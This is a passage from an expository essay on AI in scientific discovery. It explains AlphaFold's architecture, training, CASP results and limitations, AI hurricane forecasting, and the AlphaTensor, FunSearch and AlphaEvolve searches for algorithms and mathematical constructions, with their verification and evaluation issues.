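One of the main scores, the global distance test or GDT, is

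$$\text{GDT}=\frac{P_1+P_2+P_4+P_8}{4},$$

where $P_n$ is the percentage of residues that lie within $n$ ångströms of their true position. (An ångström, Å, is a ten-billionth of a metre.) If 60% of residues are within 1 Å, 80% within 2 Å, 90% within 4 Å and all of them within 8 Å, the score is 82.5.

From the mid-1990s to 2016, the predictions improved slowly and remained poor for difficult proteins. *AlphaFold 2 and NMR Spectroscopy* describes significant improvements in 2018 and especially in 2020, when AlphaFold 2 took part.

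### Inside AlphaFold 2

AlphaFold 2 starts with a protein's sequence and searches databases for related sequences. The largest database, which the team built, covers 2.2 billion sequences. The program lines up the matches in a table, with a row for each sequence and a column for each position. If experimenters have solved the structures of similar proteins, it can use a few of them as templates.

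The first part of the network, the Evoformer, works on this table together with a second one that has an entry for every pair of positions. Its 48 blocks rely heavily on attention, which lets a network weigh how relevant each entry is to the one it is updating. Each block uses patterns of joint change in the first table to update the second, and uses the second to adjust how it weighs the first. Another step works on triangles of positions, because the distances along two sides limit the third. If position A is 5 Å from B, and B is 6 Å from C, then A and C can't be more than 11 Å apart.

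The second part, the structure module, produces coordinates. It treats each residue as a separate rigid piece, starts all the pieces at the same point, and moves and turns them over several rounds. During these rounds, it doesn't require neighbours in the chain to stay joined, so it can correct one region without moving the rest. The whole network then takes its own output as input and repeats the process.

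Jumper and his co-authors extracted a draft structure after every block. For one protein, LmrP, the right structure appeared within the first few layers. For ORF8, a protein from the virus that causes COVID-19, the network kept rearranging the pieces almost until the end.

In training, the main score compares the prediction with the experimental structure. In simplified form, it is

$$L=\frac{1}{KN}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min\left(d_{\max},\ \left\lVert R_k^{-1}(x_i-t_k)-\hat R_k^{-1}(\hat x_i-\hat t_k)\right\rVert\right).$$

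Here $x_i$ is the predicted position of atom $i$, while $R_k$ and $t_k$ are the predicted orientation and position of residue $k$. Hats mark the experimental values. The formula measures how far every atom is from where it should be relative to each residue in turn. The cap $d_{\max}$ stops a few badly misplaced atoms from dominating the score. Unlike a score based only on distances between atoms, this one distinguishes a protein from its mirror image.

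The network also estimates its own accuracy at each residue, on a scale from 0 to 100 called pLDDT. Across 10,795 protein chains newer than the training data, the average estimate had a correlation of 0.76 with the true accuracy.

One stage of AlphaFold's training slightly resembles self-play. An early version of the network predicted structures for about 350,000 sequences. The researchers kept the confident predictions and trained a new network on a mixture of these and experimental structures. This improved accuracy considerably, although nobody had checked the predictions in a laboratory. Training on experimental structures alone already gave good results, so the predictions were a supplement. The goal throughout was to match structures that people had measured, and AlphaFold could not change that goal.

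### The result at CASP14

The 2020 contest, CASP14, drew 146 entries. Jumper and colleagues report results for 87 protein domains, the separate compact units that make up many proteins. AlphaFold 2's median backbone error was 0.96 Å, compared with 2.8 Å for the next best method. For comparison, a carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide. Counting all atoms, the errors were 1.5 Å and 3.5 Å. These figures leave out the worst-fitting 5% of residues in each structure, which protects against flaws in the experimental data but can also hide real mistakes. *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates* reports that AlphaFold 2 got 244.0 on the summed score used by the contest's website, while the runner-up, a team called BAKER, got 92.1.

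The AlphaFold team also tested the system on 3,144 protein chains that had no close relative in its training data and whose structures were released after its training cutoff. The median error was 1.46 Å. This test lacked CASP's independent assessors, but it covered far more proteins and scored whole chains, which are harder to get right than single domains.

CASP can include only proteins whose structures experimenters can determine. Proteins without a stable shape are largely missing from both the contest and the training data, so a high score is weak evidence of a model's accuracy on them.

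The CASP results are also hard to call discoveries. AlphaFold 2 predicted structures better than any other team, but the experimenters already had the answers. The predictions that would tell biologists something new are for proteins nobody has measured, and most of those predictions remain unchecked. CASP therefore shows that AlphaFold has a superhuman *ability* to predict structures. A particular prediction must be both new and confirmed to count as a superhuman discovery.

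### AlphaFold 3 and its successors

AlphaFold 2 mainly predicted the structures of proteins on their own. Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, extended the method to proteins combined with DNA, RNA, ions and small molecules such as drugs. They replaced the structure module with a diffusion model, which learns during training to recover the positions of randomly displaced atoms. To make a prediction, the model starts from random positions and refines them step by step.

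*On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery* reports that, on a standard set of proteins with small molecules attached, AlphaFold 3 placed the molecule within 2 Å of its true position in 80.5% of cases, and in 93.2% when it was also given the location of the binding site. Vina, a widely used physics-based program, succeeds in about 60% of cases even when given the location. On RNA structures from the 2022 contest, however, AlphaFold 3 did worse than the best entry that had human help.

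By 2025, open-source programs such as Boltz-1 and Chai-1 had reached similar accuracy. In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company spun out of Google DeepMind, announced IsoDDE. The company claims that IsoDDE doubles AlphaFold 3's accuracy on protein–drug structures that differ greatly from the training data, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI drug discovery spinoff Isomorphic Labs claims major leap*. This would be an important advance, but the company has kept the system proprietary, and Scientific American reported that scientists building open-source tools had to guess how to match it.

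In May 2026 Biohub, a research institute in California, released ESMFold2 and a free atlas of 1.1 billion predicted protein structures. Biohub says ESMFold2 surpasses AlphaFold 3, including on antibodies bound to their targets. *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* (Callaway and Naddaf, 2026) quotes the computational biologist Martin Steinegger, who asks how well the model handles proteins very different from known ones. His team had found the first ESMFold rather weak on unusual structures.

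The most recent contest, CASP17, took place in 2026. *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (毛 and 杨, 2026) reports that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first in several categories. The team's system runs several prediction programs side by side and selects among their results.

### Verification that others had already paid for

The only definitive check on a predicted protein structure is an experiment, and experiments are expensive, although AlphaFold is sometimes grouped with AlphaGo as a success in a field where results are easy to check. Training AlphaFold avoided this expense because experimenters had already published their results in a shared archive, the Protein Data Bank. A computer can compare a prediction with a stored structure almost instantly and as often as needed.

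A rough calculation gives the size of this advantage. The final network trained on about 10 million samples before fine-tuning, a quarter of them from the archive, so it made about 2.5 million comparisons with experimental structures. If each comparison had needed a new six-month experiment, training would have taken 1.25 million years of laboratory work. Solving 100,000 proteins once at the same rate takes 50,000 years of work, which thousands of scientists could share over several decades. *Starting at Go* (Rothman, 2023) likewise describes AlphaFold as built on decades of experimental work and on statistical methods that others had gradually developed.

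The trained network then serves as a surrogate, a fast, approximate substitute for a slow or costly evaluator. Once the program has gathered the related sequences, the network predicts the structure of a 384-residue protein in about a minute on one graphics processor.

Recent work with general AI models suggests that checking a structure without the archive is hard. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng et al., 2026) tested how well 12 coding agents could predict structures from the 2024 contest without specialised neural networks. The best agent, Fable 5.2, averaged a GDT score of 56.9 with access to databases of sequences and structures, and 24.1 without them. With databases, the agents scored nearly as high as AlphaFold 3 on proteins with a close match among known structures, but less than half as high on proteins with no match.

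Zheng and colleagues also tested whether two physics-based scoring methods could pick the more accurate of two attempts by the same agent. The methods did barely better than random guessing. An agent that can't reliably tell good attempts from bad ones gains little by making more, whereas a Go program can play millions of games and always learn who won. Ouyang's *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning* attributes general models' success at folding to recall. The contest was two years old, so the agents may also have seen some of its answers in training.

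Another difference is that the rules of Go can score any finished game, while a stored archive can score a prediction only for a protein already in it. If AlphaFold predicts the shape of a protein outside the archive, no automatic procedure can definitively correct the prediction, so AlphaFold can't learn from its mistakes there as AlphaGo Zero could.

### The same approach to hurricanes

Weather forecasting also has an archive, because satellites, aircraft and weather stations have recorded the atmosphere for decades. Google DeepMind trained a model on these records to predict how weather develops. In September, Lowry (2026) reported in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* that the model had predicted the paths of that year's storms more accurately than every other publicly available model in the Atlantic and in the eastern and central Pacific. It also beat the US National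 Hurricane Center's official track forecasts for the second season in a row.

*AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (Google DeepMind, 2026) says the improvement can give people an extra day of warning. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) describes how, in October, conventional models first predicted that Hurricane Isaias would head towards southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's model correctly predicted the western Florida Panhandle from the start. The season's averages are better evidence, because one correct forecast could be luck.

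Every hurricane forecast is a blind test, because it comes out before anyone knows the storm's path. Measurements of the storm are added to the archive within days, whereas protein databases grow only when someone chooses a protein and pays to study it. A correct forecast isn't much of a discovery, since everyone would have learned the storm's path within the week. But AI hurricane forecasting does show that AlphaFold's success wasn't peculiar to proteins, because a fixed objective and a large archive of measurements were also enough to surpass expert forecasters.

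### New families and folds

The strongest argument for counting AlphaFold's output as discovery is what biologists have found in it. DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute published predicted structures for over 200 million proteins, and two groups searched the collection in 2023.

In *Uncovering new families and folds in the natural protein universe*, Durairaj, Waterhouse and colleagues (2023) linked proteins with similar sequences into a network and looked for groups of unknown function. In one group of 1,222 proteins, the predicted structure matched nothing in the Protein Data Bank. A second program predicted from the structure that the proteins might bind DNA or similar molecules. Their genes usually sat beside a partner gene, and one of the partners was distantly related to a known antitoxin. Bacteria often carry toxin-antitoxin pairs, in which the toxin stops growth and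 the antitoxin neutralises the toxin. AlphaFold also predicted with high confidence that the protein and its partner would fit together.

The researchers then tested pairs from six bacterial species in the laboratory. Each suspected toxin stopped *E. coli* from growing, and adding its partner restored growth. They named the toxin TumE. The experiment confirmed what the proteins do but did not check their predicted shapes.

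Researchers also searched for structures made of parts that are rare or absent in the Protein Data Bank, and found a shallow barrel with long, petal-like loops, which they called the β-flower. It resembles a known family of proteins, but the chain runs through it differently. The evidence for the β-flower consists of predictions and a short pattern that recurs in the sequences.

Durairaj and her co-authors also report 290 possible new protein families, but AlphaFold contributed less to finding these. They looked for groups of proteins to which a language model had given very inconsistent names, on the theory that the model makes up names for proteins unlike those in its training data. AlphaFold mainly served to limit the search to proteins with confidently predicted structures. Sakuma, Koike and Ota (2024) used AlphaFold more directly in *Dual‐wield NTPases*, finding an enzyme family with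 an unusual shape by searching the predicted structures themselves.

In *Clustering predicted structures at the scale of the known protein universe* (2023), Barrio-Hernandez, Yeo and colleagues sorted the whole collection by shape. Comparing every structure with every other would have taken about ten years on their computer, so they devised a faster method that took five days. It produced 2.30 million groups with at least two members. Of these, 31% matched no known structure or family, but those groups contained only 4% of the proteins. Most proteins in nature therefore resemble something biologists had already described, at least in part. The researchers also found bacterial proteins shaped like parts of the human immune system, which may point to shared ancestry.

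In unfamiliar structures that AlphaFold had rated above 90 for confidence, the researchers also identified 1,770 apparent pockets where another molecule might bind. About a third of these pockets took in over 40% of the protein, a sign that the structure wasn't compact. After inspecting examples, the researchers suspected that several predictions were wrong. A search of 200 million predictions for the strangest shapes will turn up some of the worst mistakes along with real novelties, so an unfamiliar fold needs more support than a high confidence score.

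In all these studies, people decided what to look for and recognised what was interesting, while AlphaFold predicted the structures of one protein after another. That is a good reason to call the discoveries joint work, but AlphaFold's share wasn't trivial, because nobody could have searched these structures before it predicted them.

### Where the predictions fail

AlphaFold 2's accuracy drops substantially when there are fewer than about 30 related sequences, while having more than about 100 helps little. Removing two large databases, both rich in sequences from soil, seawater and similar sources, lowered the average GDT score at CASP14 by 6.1 points. Most proteins' scores hardly changed, but a few changed by more than 20 points. AlphaFold 3 still does worse on proteins with few known relatives.

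AlphaFold is also weak on proteins that take several shapes. Cereblon, which helps mark other proteins for destruction, is open when alone and closed when certain drugs bind to it. Abramson and colleagues found that AlphaFold 3 predicted the closed shape in both cases. The model typically predicts a single static structure like those in the archive, even when the real molecule keeps moving.

In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) tested how AlphaFold 3 and three similar programs respond to mutations. They began with an enzyme that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. In one test they replaced every amino acid that touches ATP with glycine, the smallest one, which removes nearly everything that holds ATP in place. All four programs still left ATP in its usual position. In another test they used phenylalanine,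 which is bulky enough to fill the space. Some programs then moved ATP, but all still favoured the old site, and several predictions had overlapping atoms.

They then ran AlphaFold 3 on 285 protein–drug structures. Whichever way they disrupted the binding site, more than half of the molecules that AlphaFold 3 had originally placed correctly stayed in the same place in its predictions. The expected answers came from chemical reasoning, not from experiments on the mutants, so a few of the molecules might really have stayed, but it's hard to believe that most of them would.

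Some changes did alter the programs' predictions. When Masters and colleagues modified a sugar step by step so that it could no longer bind well, Chai-1 moved it out of the binding site at the first step, and AlphaFold 3 moved it out gradually. The programs therefore seem to have learned some chemistry, along with a strong tendency to place molecules where similar proteins hold them.

The fixed objective probably contributes to this tendency. Jumper and colleagues describe AlphaFold 2 as trained to give the structure most likely to appear in the Protein Data Bank, and its successors learned largely from the same archive. When a drug fails to bind, there is usually no combined structure to deposit, so the archive contains many examples of binding and very few failures. A program can score well on such data without learning what prevents a molecule from binding.

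More measurements of failed binding, mutants and moving proteins would help, but someone would have to choose which ones to make and pay for them. A program could help choose, for example by proposing experiments where its confidence is lowest. It would then have more freedom in how it pursued its goal, which could still be to predict structures correctly.

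## Searching for programs with an automatic evaluator

Programs suit automated search much better than protein structures do, because a computer can test a new program by running it but can test a predicted structure only if somebody has already measured the protein. Since 2022 Google DeepMind has built three systems that take advantage of this. AlphaTensor looks for faster ways to multiply matrices, FunSearch rewrites one function inside a program, and AlphaEvolve edits whole programs. In each case people write the scoring procedure, and the system can't change it.

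### Seven multiplications instead of eight

A matrix is a grid of numbers, and computers multiply matrices constantly, for example when they draw graphics or train neural networks. The usual method for two 2×2 matrices takes eight multiplications, because each of the four entries in the result is a sum of two products. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes seven:

$$\begin{aligned}
m_1&=a_{11}(b_{12}-b_{22}), & m_2&=(a_{11}+a_{12})\,b_{22},\\
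m_3&=(a_{21}+a_{22})\,b_{11}, & m_4&=(a_{12}-a_{22})(b_{21}+b_{22}),\\
m_5&=(a_{11}+a_{22})(b_{11}+b_{22}), & m_6&=a_{22}(b_{21}-b_{11}),\\
m_7&=(a_{21}-a_{11})(b_{11}+b_{12}).
\end{aligned}$$

Sums and differences of these products give all four entries. For example, the top-right entry, $a_{11}b_{12}+a_{12}b_{22}$, equals $m_1+m_2$ because the $a_{11}b_{22}$ terms cancel.

Strassen's method needs more additions, but it is faster on large matrices because the entries can themselves be matrices. A 4×4 matrix splits into four 2×2 blocks. Multiplying two such matrices takes seven block multiplications, each of which takes seven ordinary ones, for a total of 49 instead of the usual 64. Larger matrices can be split the same way repeatedly. Multiplying large blocks takes far more computation than adding them, so the number of multiplications determines how quickly the total computation grows with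 matrix size.

*Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022) turned the search for such algorithms into a single-player game. The game starts with a three-dimensional array of zeros and ones that records which products belong in each entry of the result. Each move subtracts a simple array $u\otimes v\otimes w$, which stands for one multiplication. The vectors $u$ and $v$ specify which combinations of entries to multiply, and $w$ specifies where the product goes. If the player reduces the array to zero, the moves form a correct algorithm. The player loses one point per move, and a player who runs out of moves loses more points, based on an estimate of how many further moves the remaining array needs.

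AlphaTensor learned this game with an extended version of AlphaZero's method. For most sizes of interest, there are more than a trillion possible moves at each step, far more than in chess or Go, so the program considers only a sample of them. Random play would hardly ever reach zero, so the researchers created examples of success for the program to learn from. They added up randomly chosen moves, which gave arrays whose solutions they already knew. Training on both these arrays and the real problem worked much better than training on either alone.

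In arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, AlphaTensor found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices with 47 multiplications, compared with 49 for Strassen's method applied twice. In ordinary arithmetic, it reduced the best known number of multiplications for a 4×5 matrix times a 5×5 matrix from 80 to 76. It didn't beat 49 for 4×4 matrices in ordinary arithmetic, but it found more than 14,000 essentially different methods that use 49, when only Strassen's had been known before.

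AlphaTensor's game worked for matrix multiplication, but Davis (2025), in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, writes that DeepMind conceded the system was a dead end because its researchers hadn't been able to extend it to other kinds of problems.

### FunSearch and the cap set problem

FunSearch replaced the specialised game player with a language model, which can suggest changes to a program for almost any purpose. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, describe a search that starts with two pieces of code from the user. One scores a candidate solution. The other is a skeleton program that produces candidates, with one function left for the language model to rewrite. The search then repeats six steps:

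1. Pick two earlier versions of the function, favouring high scores, and put them in a prompt with the better one last.
2. Ask the language model to write the next version.
3. Run the skeleton with the new function in it, within limits on time and memory.
4. Score the output.
5. Store the function and its score in a database, or discard it if it failed or produced something invalid.
6. Draw two versions again and build the next prompt.

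Progress accumulates in the database over roughly a million attempts, while the language model itself doesn't learn during the search. To keep the stored programs varied, FunSearch divides them into separate populations called islands. Every four hours it clears the worse-performing half of the islands and restarts each with a copy of the best program from a surviving island.

The best-known result concerns cap sets. Each list of $n$ digits, where every digit is 0, 1 or 2, is a point in an $n$-dimensional grid. A cap set is a collection of these points in which no three sum to zero modulo 3. Equivalently, no three points lie on a line, if lines may leave one side of the grid and re-enter on the other.

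With $n=2$ there are nine points, and the largest cap set has four, for example (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). A cap set of five is impossible. The plane divides into three parallel lines, each containing at most two points of the cap set, so five points would have to split 2, 2 and 1. Let $P$ be the point alone on its line. The other three lines through $P$ contain the remaining four points, so at least one of these lines contains two of them, which together with $P$ makes three points on a line.

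Mathematicians know the exact maximum only up to $n=6$, where it is 112. For $n=8$ there are 6,561 points, and far too many collections of them to check one by one. The skeleton in FunSearch builds a cap set greedily, repeatedly adding the highest-priority point that doesn't complete a line. The language model writes the function that assigns the priorities. If every point has the same priority and ties go to the first in numerical order, the skeleton finds the four-point set above, but in eight dimensions it reaches only 256 points. Combining the 112-point set with the four-point set gives 448. The record before FunSearch was 496, which people had reached by combining smaller sets in a more complicated way. FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points without any instructions for combining sets.

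Only four of 140 runs found it. The 136 failures hardly matter because each run costs little and a computer can confirm the result, but they would matter a great deal if each run required a laboratory experiment.

The size of the largest cap sets grows roughly like $C^n$ as $n$ increases, and the best proven lower bound on $C$ was 2.2180. FunSearch first raised it to 2.2184. When the researchers read the program, they noticed that it treated the coordinates symmetrically in four groups of three. They restricted the search to symmetric solutions, which let it handle larger cases, and the bound rose to 2.2202. Romera-Paredes and colleagues call this the largest improvement in 20 years, though the best upper bound is still much higher, at 2.756.

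FunSearch also worked on bin packing, in which items arrive one at a time and must go into as few equal bins as possible. A common rule puts each item into the fullest bin that still has room. FunSearch found a rule that does this only when the fit is very tight and otherwise usually picks a roomier bin, because a small leftover gap may never be filled. On simulated sets of 100,000 items, the common rule used 3.79% more bins than a theoretical minimum, while FunSearch's rule used 0.03% more. The rules it beat are simple, so this is weaker evidence of superhuman discovery than the cap set, but a company could use the new rule immediately.

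### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve keeps FunSearch's loop but relaxes most of its limits. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) report in *AlphaEvolve* that it can rewrite hundreds of lines across a whole file, whereas FunSearch rewrote one function of up to 20 lines. AlphaEvolve's language models usually propose replacements for particular passages of code. A fast model supplies many suggestions, and a stronger, slower one occasionally supplies better ones. The system runs easy tests on new programs first, and runs harder tests only on the promising ones. Its database combines islands with a method inspired by the quality-diversity algorithm MAP-Elites, so the search keeps a variety of programs while optimizing a score that people have set.

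A search typically takes thousands of attempts instead of millions, probably in part because a larger share of a stronger language model's suggestions are useful. This leaves more time for each test. FunSearch needed tests that finished within about 20 minutes on one processor, while AlphaEvolve can use around 100 hours of computing time to test a single candidate.

For many mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve evolves a program that *searches* for the answer. Each program gets the best object found so far and a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve on it. Its score depends on how much it improves the object. One slow call to a language model can therefore produce a program that quickly searches millions of candidates. Programs that make large, rough improvements tend to do well early on, and those that make fine adjustments do well later. As Novikov and colleagues describe it, a human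 defines "What?" and the system figures out "How?", so AlphaEvolve can invent its own search methods but does not choose the objective.

For matrix multiplication, AlphaEvolve began with a standard program that starts from random numbers and adjusts them until they nearly form a valid algorithm. In 15 successful edits, it changed how the program adjusted the numbers, added random noise to help it explore, and added a penalty that pushed the numbers towards whole and half numbers. The evaluator ran each version from many random starts and recorded the lowest number of multiplications and how often the program reached it, so a version could score higher for being more reliable before it set a record. The evaluator also rounded the numbers before checking them, so that approximate algorithms would not pass.

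AlphaEvolve improved the record for 14 sizes of matrix. The table compares some of its results with AlphaTensor's.

| Matrices | Usual method | Earlier record | New result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 by 4×4, where 1 + 1 = 0 | 64 | 49 | 47 (AlphaTensor) |
| 4×5 by 5×5 | 100 | 80 | 76 (AlphaTensor) |
| 4×4 by 4×4, complex numbers | 64 | 49 | 48 (AlphaEvolve) |
| 3×4 by 4×7 | 84 | 66 | 63 (AlphaEvolve) |
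| 5×5 by 5×5 | 125 | 93 | 93 (AlphaEvolve) |

Other researchers have built similar systems. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system that matched or surpassed AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks, so the approach doesn't depend on anything only Google has.

### What one multiplication is worth

The 4×4 result received the most attention because nobody had improved on Strassen's 49 multiplications in this setting for 56 years. If a program splits large matrices repeatedly, the saving grows with their size. Two 4,096×4,096 matrices can each be split into a 4×4 grid of blocks six times in succession, and $(48/49)^6$ is about 0.88, so the new method would use about 12% fewer multiplications.

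Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, doubted that this had much practical value. AlphaEvolve's algorithm uses complex numbers even when the matrices contain only real ones, and multiplying two complex numbers takes three real multiplications. For real matrices, the algorithm therefore needs between 50 and 144 real multiplications. Davis also pointed out that its running time would grow as $n^{2.792}$. Theorists already know methods whose time grows as $n^{2.37}$, although those are completely impractical.

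Davis's objection about complex numbers was correct when he made it, but mathematicians soon found a version of the algorithm without them. In *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025) used a change of coordinates to turn AlphaEvolve's algorithm into one with only ordinary fractions. Such a change never alters the number of multiplications, so the new version also needs 48. It works in every number system except those where 1 + 1 = 0, and there AlphaTensor's algorithm needs only 47. A follow-up, *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026), gives a version with smaller numerical errors.

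The claim to be first is less secure. Dumas and his co-authors note that someone had announced a similar result earlier. Novikov and colleagues themselves mention methods that use fewer than 49 multiplications but can't be applied repeatedly to larger matrices. AlphaEvolve also improved results for 13 other matrix sizes, so its record doesn't depend on this one case.

### Sixty-seven problems

A few famous successes don't show how often a method works. Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems and reported that it matched the best known answer on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. Davis complained that they published the statements of only the 13 problems where it had improved on the best known answer. They also didn't report how much human time and computing each result took.

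One of the 13 was the kissing problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one without overlapping. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593, one more than the previous record. Mathematicians have proved that no arrangement can have more than 868. Davis, who stressed that he isn't an expert on these problems, thought the human work behind that record was more mathematically interesting, because it came from general methods that also produced results in other dimensions.

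Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and two colleagues, including the mathematician Terence Tao, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems and reported both successes and failures in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025). According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, AlphaEvolve improved slightly on the best known result in 23 cases, equalled it in 36 and fell short in eight.

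Most of the problems ask for an object that makes some number as large or as small as possible, which is what AlphaEvolve is designed to find, so the 34% success rate isn't an estimate for mathematics as a whole. AlphaEvolve generally can't prove that no better object exists. In some of the 36 ties, the known answer is probably already the best possible, so a tie isn't necessarily a failure.

Georgiev and colleagues judge that AlphaEvolve excels at finding constructions "already within reach of current mathematics" that nobody had found because the right combination of standard ideas takes so long to work out. They think it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need deep new insights. Gómez-Serrano told Quanta Magazine that an expert in the relevant area might have obtained any one of the results in a few months. His team needed a day or two for each, often without being experts in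 the area. The discoveries are superhuman in that they beat every earlier human result, but AlphaEvolve's advantage is mostly speed and persistence.

Expert advice still made a large difference. One example is the problem of Nikodym sets in a $q\times q$ grid with wrap-around lines. A set is Nikodym if every point of the grid lies on a line that, apart from that point itself, is entirely inside the set. The aim is to leave out as many points as possible. AlphaEvolve at first left out a number of points proportional to $q\log q$. After the researchers told it that leaving out about $q^{3/2}$ was possible, without saying how, it soon found ways to do so. The scoring rule hadn't changed, but the hint revealed that a much better answer existed, which is information that nobody has about a truly open problem.

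In another case several AI systems took a result from pattern to proof. A Kakeya set contains a line in every direction, and mathematicians want the smallest one. In three dimensions, for primes $p$ that leave remainder 1 when divided by 4, AlphaEvolve found a set with at most

$$\tfrac14p^3+\tfrac78p^2-\tfrac18$$

points. For $p=13$ that is 697 of the 2,197 points available. Google's reasoning system Deep Think proved the formula, and AlphaProof turned the proof into a form that Lean could check. The improvement over the earlier bound was slight. In four and five dimensions the proofs were too hard for AlphaProof, and the researchers checked them by hand.

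A search with a fixed objective can also find something nobody was looking for. In October 2025 a group of mathematicians used AlphaEvolve to study permutations, the possible orderings of a set of items. They wanted pairs of permutations with a large "d-invariant", a measure of how complex the structure between them is. According to Quanta Magazine, AlphaEvolve produced about 50 lines of code, and Jordan Ellenberg noticed that the code shrank to about five lines when the number of items was a power of two. The group then realised that the structures it found were enormous hypercubes, which are cubes in many dimensions. "We didn't ask AlphaEvolve to find big hypercubes," Ellenberg said. The search was set up only to increase a score, and the mathematicians recognised that its by-product was more interesting.

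### Which problems suit the method

Romera-Paredes and colleagues named three conditions under which FunSearch works best: a fast evaluator, a score that measures how much better one candidate is than another, and a program skeleton with a single part to improve. AlphaEvolve can use a slower evaluator and improve more than one part of a program, but it still benefits greatly from that kind of score. Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve does best when the score changes smoothly and sometimes struggles otherwise.

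They illustrate this with a problem about arranging cylinders so that every pair touches. The obvious score, the number of touching pairs, doesn't change when two cylinders move from far apart to almost touching, so the search gets no credit for an important step. This is a mild case of a deceptive objective. The researchers replaced the count with a score based on the distances between cylinders, and the search became faster and more successful. A person had to see why the first score was unhelpful, but the search didn't need to abandon objectives or look for novelty.

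*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and scoring rules that best guided AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. The objective is fixed within each run, but people often revise it between runs after seeing the results. *Barbarians at the Gate* (2025), a paper on computer systems research, predicts that researchers will shift towards formulating problems and setting strategy as AI takes over the search for algorithms.

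### Gains in everyday use

Companies have many problems that satisfy these conditions, because they can measure the speed or cost of their own software. Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), lists several improvements the system made at Google. A new scheduling rule for data centres had been recovering an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources for over a year. A better way to divide up large matrix multiplications made one important operation 23% faster and cut the training time of Gemini, Google's language model, by 1%. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so it slightly sped up the training of its own successors, though Google's engineers chose that target.

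A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that engineers regularly used the system to design Google's AI chips. The system had also found better rules for managing a computer's fast memory in two days, a task that previously took people months. In Spanner, one of Google's databases, it reduced the amount of extra data written to storage by 20%. It improved software that corrects DNA sequencing errors, reducing errors in detecting genetic variants by 30%. It also improved a neural network that looks for workable settings for an electricity grid, raising the network's success rate from 14% to over 88%.

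These gains matter economically, but they are weaker evidence of superhuman discovery than the mathematical records, because generations of mathematicians had worked on multiplying small matrices, while perhaps only a few engineers had tried to improve a particular piece of Google's software.

### Proof in place of tests

Some programs can't be tested because the machines to run them don't exist yet. Many promising uses of quantum computers need thousands of reliable qubits, the quantum counterpart of bits, and at least a billion operations. Ordinary computers can simulate such programs only in small or restricted cases. Google Research's *AI as a research partner* argues that any AI method for mathematical discovery needs either a proof that a computer can check or an expert who can certify the result.

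In *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI*, Shirobokov, Jaderberg and colleagues (2026) used proofs to evaluate programs. For each problem, researchers wrote a specification in Lean that stated what the program must do and how to count the resources it uses, with blanks for the program, its resource count and the proofs. Teams of AI agents running on Gemini 4 filled in the blanks. An independent verifier then checked the proofs against a frozen copy of the specification, so that no agent could succeed by changing the problem. Romera-Paredes and colleagues had considered theorem proving unsuitable for FunSearch because Lean can only confirm whether a proof is correct, not score it by degree. Here, the resource count made it possible to rank correct programs.

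The agents received general instructions to reduce costs, but no ideas for particular problems. They shared results and dead ends on a wiki and criticised one another's proposals at scheduled conferences. They worked like a research community, but they could not choose the problem or the standard of success.

One task was to simulate how quickly hot hydrogen absorbs energy from a fast helium nucleus, which helps determine whether fusion fuel will ignite. The simulation advances in many small steps. The earlier method needed enough steps to allow for every state the qubits could represent, including physically impossible ones. The agents' program moves the electrons onto a grid of positions. At most two electrons can occupy a grid point, and the program uses this limit to keep impossible, overcrowded states from increasing the number of steps. It needs 12.8 times fewer steps, though each step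 takes 1.42 times as many of the most resource-intensive operations. It also needs 23% fewer qubits. The number of qubits multiplied by the number of these operations fell by a factor of 11.8. The same measure fell by a factor of about 8 in a simulation of a molecule's response to light, and by about 2.5 in a simulation of an enzyme that breaks down drugs.

The largest reduction, by a factor of more than 290, was for calculating arcsine, the inverse of the sine function, which many quantum algorithms use when they load data. This was the only task where tests were possible. The agents first considered only a restricted type of circuit that an ordinary computer can check in seconds, and they reduced the figure from over 108 million to 415,000. They then allowed circuits that are hard to check outside Lean, and the figure fell a further 11%, to 370,000. Nearly all of the arcsine gain therefore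 came from circuits that could be tested quickly. Formal proof made a bigger difference in the three simulations, where no such tests were available and the agents still found substantially more efficient programs.

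## Experiments that compare goal-driven and novelty-driven search

AlphaEvolve's records don't show whether a search for novelty would have found the same answers sooner, or found better ones. Answering that requires running both kinds of search on the same task, which researchers have done mostly on small problems. Searching for novelty alone has sometimes done much better than goal-driven search, but in most later experiments researchers use variety as a means to a goal that people set.

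### Robots in mazes

The best-known comparison is in *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011). Lehman and Stanley evolved small neural networks to steer a simulated robot. The robot could sense nearby walls and the rough direction of the goal. In one version of the experiment, a network scored higher the closer its robot finished to the goal, measured in a straight line. In another, it scored higher the farther its robot finished from where other robots had ended up. A control version assigned scores at random. The evolutionary algorithm and its settings were otherwise the same, and a run could test up to 250,000 networks.

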